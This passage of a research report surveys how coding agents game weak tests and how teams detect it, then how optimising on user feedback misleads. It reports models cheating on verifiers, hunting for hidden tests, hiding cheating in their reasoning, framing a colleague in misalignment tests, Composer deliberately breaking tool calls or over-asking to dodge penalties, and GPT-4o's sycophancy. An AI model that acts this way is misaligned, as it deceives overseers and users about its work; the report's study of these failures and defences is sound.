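Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data, repeated the training with five random seeds, and used the strong tests to score every model on 292 new tasks. The weak tests would count as acceptable if the data ruled out an average loss of 1.5 percentage points or more.

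The experiment did not detect a statistically clear loss from training on the weak tests. The estimated loss was 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from a gain of 0.42 points to a loss of 0.74. This limits how large the harm could be but does not rule it out, and Zhang notes that the experiment could not reliably detect losses between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. The margin of 0.75 points is also generous. Training raised scores on new tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a 0.75-point loss would cancel between a quarter and a half of the gain.

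About 9% of the attempts that the weak tests rewarded failed the strong tests, which also reject some correct code. This share did not grow during training. A second registered experiment trained two other small models for 800 steps and also found no growth, though it could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so training seems to have kept rewarding existing errors rather than teaching new ones. On the training tasks, however, the model scored 8.37 points higher on the weak tests than on the strong ones, so a team that judged progress by training reward would have been misled.

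Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with deliberately weak tests in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with an evaluator that three known tricks could fool, and checked the results with a stricter evaluator that blocks all three. When the instructions described the tricks, the pass rate on the weak evaluator rose during training, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to use the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. Models that had learned about the tricks only from training documents also began to use them.

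One likely reason for the difference is that natural errors vary from task to task, while a trick that works on every task lets training reinforce the same behaviour thousands of times. The models in the two experiments also differed in size and prior knowledge, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. Still, it suggests that a team should look first for loopholes that work across many tasks, even if its overall error rate is low.

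### Attempts to find the answer

Current models also look for shortcuts on tasks they have never seen. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models new programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer by searching the project's history for the fix, and some then searched the file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

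Because there was no answer to find, these results show how models behave when they are stuck, not how often cheating succeeds. They also show that the behaviour occurs outside well-known public benchmarks. Reading a project's history is normal engineering work, but looking for hidden tests is harder to excuse. Gui believes that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment by Hu and colleagues makes that plausible, but we cannot tell where the habit came from by looking at the attempts of finished models. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be a better test.

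An agent can also pick up cheating from another agent's code. Hu and colleagues gave ordinary models ten passing programs, written for other tasks by a model that had learned to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. This could affect systems like AlphaEvolve, which build new programs from earlier high scorers, because one successful cheat could influence many later candidates. In a related experiment, a model that combined the work of four agents, one of which cheated, almost never kept the cheating method if another agent's program had also passed.

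### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Training that rewards cheating might also affect behaviour outside programming. Anthropic reported such an effect in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes that study and an attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute. According to the paper, Anthropic told models about ways to cheat, either in the instructions or through training documents, and then trained them in real coding environments where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in unrelated tests, a pattern researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

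Golechha and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described three cheats and prohibited them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. The two Olmo models then learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

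Misalignment beyond cheating appeared much less consistently. When the model learned to cheat in runs with documents, its average rate of misaligned answers across the tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of the increase came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. One 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65% of cases, but in only 39% when the run was repeated with a different random seed. The same model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where the cheats did not work, so cheating may not explain its whole increase.

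The documents may also have contributed. Two of the four models became more misaligned after reading them, before any reinforcement learning. According to Golechha and colleagues, this did not happen in Anthropic's study. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model learned to cheat but became less misaligned.

The replication therefore supports a weaker claim than the original. Models that learn to cheat on tests can also misbehave elsewhere, but this depends on the model and the training method, and nobody can yet predict how large the effect will be. This risk is still a reason to fix flaws in a test suite before training on it, even if the wrong programs it accepts would do little harm themselves.

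### Using held-out tests

Held-out tests are the simplest remedy, and they can reveal very large failures. In the compiler run described earlier, choosing by held-out score would have kept the genuine compiler, which scored 43%, and rejected the stored answers, which scored 0%. The main drawback is the work of writing the tests. SpecBench has an average of 93 held-out tests per task, compared with 59 visible ones.

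This protection weakens if the team keeps using the same held-out tests to choose between candidates. Suppose 100 programs each meet 60% of a specification but have different faults, and the team scores them on 93 held-out tests. If the results are independent, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of the 100 scores will be about 13 points too high on average, by luck. To avoid this, a team can use one set of held-out tests to choose a program and another to measure it.

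Held-out tests can also miss what the visible tests miss, especially if the same people wrote both. The supervised compiler passed all of its 900-odd test programs, and keeping half of them hidden would not have revealed that it accepted invalid code.

### Hardening the verifier

A team can also search for exploits and repair the verifier before optimisation begins. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this with small, deliberately faulty verifiers. A verifier for short programs accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs at first, 26 once it stopped treating printed text as a correct result, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

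Stricter checkers may recognise fewer ways of writing an answer. A strict checker for mathematical answers could parse 76 of 100 responses, while a looser one could parse 90. In this small sample, the strict checker rejected none of the 40 correct answers and removed all 10 of the looser checker's false positives.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the process for realistic tasks. They first moved the verifier to a separate environment that received only the agent's finished files. A single model then alternated between attacking the verifier and repairing the flaws it found. A repair was accepted only if a reviewer approved it, known good solutions still passed, and a new agent could still solve the task honestly. The models that attacked and repaired the verifiers were weaker than the models in the final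 test.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks done in a computer terminal. The attack columns show the results when the researchers asked the model to pass the tests without doing the task.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks, no help | Successful attacks, with known exploits as hints | Successful attacks, with the verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
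| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate verifier | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Same repairs without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Hiding the verifier's code from agents is worthwhile. After all the repairs, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attacks when it could read the code, compared with 12.1% when it could not. The three checks on each repair also matter a lot, because without them the share of honest attempts that passed fell by 20 points, although attacks succeeded slightly less often. Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than collecting attacks once and making a single repair, which left the attack success rate at 72.5% or higher when the code was visible.

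With the checks in place, hardening lowered the honest pass rate by about two points on these tasks. The drop was as large as eight points on another set, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the hardened tasks, so it is unclear how well the repairs would hold up under training. However, unaided attacks succeeded at least once in three attempts on only 17.6% of the repaired tasks, and a team could leave those tasks out of training.

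### Reviewing how the agent reached its result

Tests usually check only the finished code, so they cannot distinguish a fix that the agent worked out from one that it copied. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) added a monitor that reviews the agent's commands, network access and edits during reinforcement learning. If these match a known pattern of cheating, such as looking up the original fix, the agent gets a lower reward. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

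| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, no suspicious steps | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes the tests, with suspicious steps | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a team that looked only at test results would have rejected the monitor. But clean passes rose by 20 points, which suggests that the model had been taking shortcuts on many problems it could learn to solve properly.

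These figures come from the same monitor that was used to train the model. A model that learned a new way to cheat would count as clean until somebody noticed the cheating. The Qwen Team therefore reviewed new samples after each stage of training and added the patterns they found, so the monitor needs continual updating. An independent review of apparently clean passes would show how much cheating the monitor still misses, but the published results do not include one.

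A model's written reasoning is a less reliable sign of cheating than its actions. In Hu and colleagues' experiment where models learned the tricks from documents, two of the four models hid or disguised nearly all their cheating in their reasoning, and the other two did so about 30% of the time. Golechha and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model made it less likely that the cheating would be mentioned in the reasoning.

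Asking an agent to review its own work takes few resources but gives uneven results. In the GPU study by Zhao and colleagues, self-review after each apparent improvement lowered an agent's reward-hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, however, the same method raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Hu and colleagues found that self-review reduced cheating for every model they tested, though most still cheated sometimes.

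They also had separate models decide whether to accept the code. These reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so a team that uses a model as a reviewer should withhold the test results until the review is over.

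## What user feedback says about whether users succeeded

Tests and reviewers compare finished work with a description of the task, whereas users know what they wanted, and many find out later whether they got it. A product team sees only signs of this knowledge, such as a thumbs-up, an edit that stays in the file or an annoyed follow-up message. How well a sign indicates success depends on who gave it, when they gave it and what they could check.

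### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | What it observes | Who supplies it | When | What that person can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A rating or comment | The few users who choose to respond | Usually right after the answer | Whether the answer looks clear, relevant and plausible |
| Behaviour | Accepting, keeping or undoing work | Almost everyone who receives a suggestion | Seconds to hours later | Whether the work is convenient to keep, and any fault they happened to notice |
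| Correction | A follow-up message about a problem | Users who notice a fault and think another attempt is worthwhile | In a later message | That particular fault |
| Verified success | Whether the task was done and stayed done | The user, an expert or an automatic check | Days or weeks later | The result in use, though not faults that are still hidden |

Ratings from a small minority of users are misleading if that minority is unrepresentative. In the invented coding assistant, users finish their task in 60% of sessions and leave a rating in 2%. Suppose they rate 2.5% of the sessions that succeed and 1.25% of those that fail, and that every rating is honest. In 10,000 sessions, 150 ratings would come from successes and 50 from failures, so the estimated success rate would be 75% instead of 60%. With a million sessions, the estimate would still be 75%, but its margin of error would shrink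 from about 6 percentage points to about 0.6.

Honest raters can also be wrong, because most of them respond before they have used the answer. A programmer who rates a date parser before running it is judging how the code reads. On the French chatbot site described earlier, voters judged the same text differently depending on whether it appeared gradually or all at once.

Behavioural data covers far more people than explicit feedback does, but doing nothing counts as approval. Keeping an edit takes no effort, so it stays in place whether the user checked it, never read it, or gave up on the whole project. Undoing an edit is ambiguous too, since the user may have changed their mind about what they wanted.

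Negative feedback is common in long conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from a free chatbot service. Feedback on the previous answer appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards, and most of it was negative. The researchers counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative feedback, so many of these messages did not report an error. Every conversation had at least two user messages, so the count leaves out people who stopped after one answer, whether satisfied or frustrated.

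Finding corrections automatically is difficult. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but even two human annotators sometimes disagreed about the type of feedback. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

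Praise can indicate different things in different datasets. Requests that led to praise were of higher quality than a random sample on WildChat, but of lower quality on LMSYS, a set of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. Liu and colleagues read the LMSYS requests and found that many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it for complying. These users had in a sense succeeded, but few teams would want more successes of this kind.

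Verified success comes closest to the outcome because somebody checks the result after it has been put to use, for example to see whether a bug has come back after two weeks or whether anyone has had to revert the change. Organisations can also hold the work to the standard they apply to their own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that led its index of benchmark scores.

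Even verified success leaves open whether the assistant made any difference. A user who fixed the bug might have fixed it sooner alone.

### The dispute over feedback in conversations

A follow-up such as "the y-axis has no label" identifies a specific fault, and that should help a model write a better answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on answers that had drawn complaints. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote one replacement using the complaint and another from the original request alone, and a reward model compared the two. On LMSYS, the reward model preferred the replacement that used the complaint in 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 19% when it was not.

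Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each kind of replacement, using conversations from either source. Models trained on the replacements that used complaints scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, they scored lower in all four, in one case 31.8 instead of 51.7. Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy learning signal. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

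In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained and had models revise the answer with and without the complaint. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each revision had fixed the issue. They argue that the feedback was useful but that the evaluation failed to detect its usefulness.

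| Model that revised the answer | Issues fixed without feedback | Issues fixed with feedback | Judge picks the fixed answer when only the revision with feedback fixed the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the judge compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint. It often chose the revision that it had earlier judged to still have the fault. If other automatic judges do the same, evaluations such as the one by Liu and colleagues will undervalue feedback.

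The figures for real conversations are weak evidence, however. Nobody had an independent record of what was wrong with each answer, so "fixed" meant that the revision addressed the complaint. That test favours revisions written with the complaint in view, even if the user was mistaken. Human annotators checked 63 of the judge's verdicts, and their agreement with the judge was low (kappa 0.24). If the annotators and the judge each called 60% of the answers fixed, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 64% of cases, compared with 52% by chance.

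Random mistakes by the judge cannot easily explain both its low agreement with the annotators and the large gains. If the judge and the annotators label the same share of answers as fixed, and the judge errs equally often on both kinds of revision, the measured difference will be only about a quarter of the real one. The 27-point gain for the small model would then imply a real gain of more than 100 points, which is impossible. So either the judge's errors favoured the revisions written with feedback, or agreement in the 63 cases was lower than the true agreement. The second is possible because a sample that small is compatible with a kappa anywhere from about 0 to 0.5.

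The researchers got firmer evidence by planting errors themselves. They damaged each of 500 good answers in four ways, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. A simulated user then said how to fix the error. This feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. The judge and the annotators agreed well on these cases, with a kappa of 0.81. In the 205 cases where the large model corrected the error only with feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time and the uncorrected one 39% of the time.

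This experiment supports the claim about judges better than the claim about users. The judge could recognise a fix when Don-Yehiya and colleagues told it what to look for, but often missed the fault when they didn't. However, the experiment simulated users who always knew what was wrong, and real users often don't.

The models also corrected more of the planted errors when the feedback was more detailed. Compared with no feedback, explaining the fix raised the share corrected by about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Pointing out the problem without the fix raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10. A thumbs-down contains no more information than saying the answer was wrong, so a team that collects only ratings loses most of what a dissatisfied user could have told it.

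Biased judging probably does not explain all of the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues used the same judge for both benchmarks, and the models trained on feedback did better on one and worse on the other. The judge may have missed more on the harder questions, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that feedback would have helped on those questions.

Some of the noise may come from complaints that apply to only one person, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out such cases, which left only 48% of the complaints. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter. A model that learned from the vegan complaint might start leaving cheese out of everyone's recipes. But the complaint is still useful to a team that only wants to know whether this user got what they wanted, so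 corrections can be good evidence of failure even if they are poor training data.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Users can be wrong about their own results even when they are experts and have just done the work. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial by METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect was

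S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time.

Before starting, the developers predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had also predicted a cut, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

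The developers also recorded the measured times themselves, task by task. They could report how long a task took, but they misjudged how that compared with the time the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. Random assignment provides that comparison on average. The trial also came close to measuring verified success, because the developers put their work through each project's usual review and the measured times included making any changes the reviewers wanted.

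The slowdown may not apply elsewhere, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and the tools are now far out of date. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of their own speed-up a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that its data are unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

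| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Some developers declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

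Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on four of ten tasks and 5% on the other six, and all tasks take equally long without it. The average saving is 23%. If developers withhold the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Adding more tasks of the same kind as the remaining six will only make that wrong figure more precise.

METR (2026) therefore thinks its late-2025 estimates probably understate the real speed-up, and that developers in early 2026 were faster with AI than the first trial found. But it considers the new data very weak evidence of how much faster.

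One way round the problem is to give everybody the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two AI models, so METR's trials still give no reliable figure for how much faster people work with current tools than without AI. A speed-up is much more likely, though, than a slowdown like that of early 2025.

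Surveys cannot fill this gap, but they show how much the answers depend on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent believed that AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more value they produced were between 1.4 and 2 times. People may really be three times as fast at the tasks they now do but gain less value because many of those tasks were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly reports that developers write much more code when they use AI, without a matching rise in new software released.

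The survey answers on value could be inflated too. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so respondents may also differ from technical workers in general.

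### What people engage with and what they say they want

People may say one thing and do another, so behaviour is sometimes trusted more than stated opinion. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter by collecting both for the same posts. At the time, Twitter ordered its main feed by predicting whether a user would engage with a post, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts that this feed would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that the person followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

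The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Users want to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Users want to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |

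Users preferred the engagement feed by only 0.06 SD. If preferences were normally distributed, a random post from that feed would beat a random post from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political posts, users preferred the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site. An optimiser scored on time spent would have kept the engagement feed, but scoring on stated preference would have shown almost no benefit from it and a loss on political posts.

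The same could happen with a coding assistant. A programmer who accepts many suggestions over a long session may be making good progress, or may be stuck and trying one suggestion after another.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten posts each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want therefore introduces its own bias. Similarly, a programmer might prefer an assistant that never questions their design, and end up with worse software.

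The study observed each feed at one moment, so it could not measure what happens as writers adapt to the ranking. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The simulated feed could choose from only about 20 posts per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. These limits do not make engagement a better measure of what users want, but the size of the gap between the two could differ on other platforms.

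### Which signals come closest to success

Checking a random sample of sessions is the closest measure of whether users succeeded, if the check happens after they have used the results. Specific corrections come next, but they are evidence only of failure, because a user who makes no correction may have succeeded or given up. Kept edits cover more people, but users may keep an edit because they approve of it or because they haven't paid attention to it. Waiting longer before counting an edit as kept gives users more chances to find a fault. Immediate ratings, time spent and users' own estimates of their speed-up are the weakest measures of success.

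Collecting more of the same data reduces random noise, but four errors remain however much a team collects:

- **Who responds.** If successful users rate more often, ratings overstate success at any scale. The team has to follow up on sessions chosen at random, including those of people who left.
- **What users cannot see.** A million users who have never met a leap day cannot report that the date parser crashes on one. Somebody with the right knowledge has to inspect the work.
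- **What would have happened otherwise.** Surveying 16,000 developers instead of 16 would give a more precise estimate of what they believe about their speed. Random assignment is needed to find out whether they are right.
- **Which tasks enter the data.** If people keep their hardest or most suitable tasks out, the average describes only the tasks that remain. A fixed set of tasks avoids this, though it may not resemble what people would choose to do.

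A small unbiased sample can therefore give a more accurate estimate than a large biased one. In the coding assistant example, 20,000 volunteered ratings gave a success rate of 75% when the true rate was 60%. An estimate from 100 randomly chosen sessions would typically be off by about 5 points instead of 15, as long as the team could establish what happened in nearly all of those sessions.

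## What happens when a product is optimised on user feedback

User feedback can mislead a team about how users are doing. An optimiser scored on that feedback will keep any change that raises its score, whether or not the change helps users. Cursor, OpenAI and Meta have each trained models on the reactions of live users and published some of the results.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Tab, a feature of Cursor's code editor, predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept these suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data.

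Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user would accept it at least 25% of the time. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

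This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show only those suggestions. For any other threshold c, the rewards would be 1 − c and −c. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

The training method uses reactions to the model's suggestions to estimate how a small change in the weights would alter the average reward. The estimate is only valid for suggestions produced with the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours when the article appeared.

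The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users benefited from fewer interruptions. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. These figures don't show whether the accepted code was correct.

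The effects of optimising a product on user feedback are hard to study without a large user base. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the system with a similar training loop, but the team had too few users and used a language model to rate the suggestions instead. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, overtaking that of a model from the same family that was about 20 times larger but had not received this training. The same judge's ratings were used for both training and testing, so the small model may mostly have learned to produce suggestions that this judge rates highly.

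### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole requests instead of suggesting the next edit. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, across billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's data systems turn those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
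4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Its main attraction is that the feedback comes from real programmers, whom Cursor cannot simulate well, although it can simulate their computers fairly well. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano also says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and tries tricks in simulation that it does not use in production.

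Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without error bars, sample sizes or starting values. Cursor has so much traffic that chance is probably less of a concern than a possible change in which edits the model attempts. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of the resulting edits, while the other 20 are hard and users keep half. Users then keep 82 of 100 edits. If the agent stops attempting the hard requests, users keep 72 of 80, so the share of edits kept rises from 82% to 90% even though users get less done. Nothing published suggests that this explains the 2.28%, but Composer did learn to do something very similar at one point.

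### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

The first problem that Jackson and colleagues report involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Broken calls could score better than genuine attempts because they were discarded. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, a genuine attempt at a task that the model solves 20% of the time earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt earns 0. Discarded examples do not change the weights, so training never reinforced the broken calls directly. But it kept making genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, which made broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by including the broken calls as negative examples.

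Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but there was no point at which asking more questions lowered the reward. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

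The Tab model can also avoid a penalty by doing nothing, since showing no suggestion earns zero. This is intentional, because a programmer loses little without a suggestion. Someone who asks Composer for a change loses much more if none arrives, so the reward for avoiding the work has to be lower.

### Whether real users expose gaming

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward calculation can have a flaw. However, they argue that gaming the reward is harder to sustain with real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will react badly, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

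The last point is true by definition, so it doesn't help settle whether the reward captures what users want. The bug-report argument is stronger, but it only works if users notice the fault, dislike it, and react in a way that lowers the reward. In both Composer failures, users could presumably see that they had not received the edit they asked for. Their reactions did not correct the model because Cursor had thrown away the examples with broken calls and had not made the reward penalise excessive questions. Engineers spotted the lack of edits by watching a metric other than the reward.

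Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, well inside the five-hour update cycle. But if a user discovers a fault after two weeks, Cursor may have updated the model 67 times by then, and each update could have rewarded the same fault. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring feedback that is less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

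*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar case for training a video recommender on real reactions. It compares training on users' actual behaviour with training on a reward model that predicts it, and describes the reward model as more open to reward hacking. In a live test, training on actual behaviour increased time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the reward model. This is at most evidence that real reactions are better for raising engagement. Using them avoids the reward model's prediction errors, but, as with Twitter's feed, more time in an app need not mean that users are better off.

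### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

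OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted sum with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

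0.3w > 0.1(1 − w)

which means when w is above 0.25. Two changes that each shift 0.15 of the weight to user approval would both pass if the company tested them separately. Combined, they would raise w to 0.30 and make flattery the better strategy.

OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good. The automated evaluations found no problems, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to four employees, these users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The update therefore improved a measure of retention, which many companies would use as their main measure of success. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users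 liked the answers at the time.

People who had talked to the model at length raised objections. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI decided that the positive signals from users outweighed these doubts, and later said this decision was wrong.

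OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The complaints came from the most vocal users, so they do not prove that the A/B test was wrong about the average user. Most people may well have liked the update, in which case user approval would be even less reliable for detecting this kind of problem.

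### What OpenAI changed afterwards

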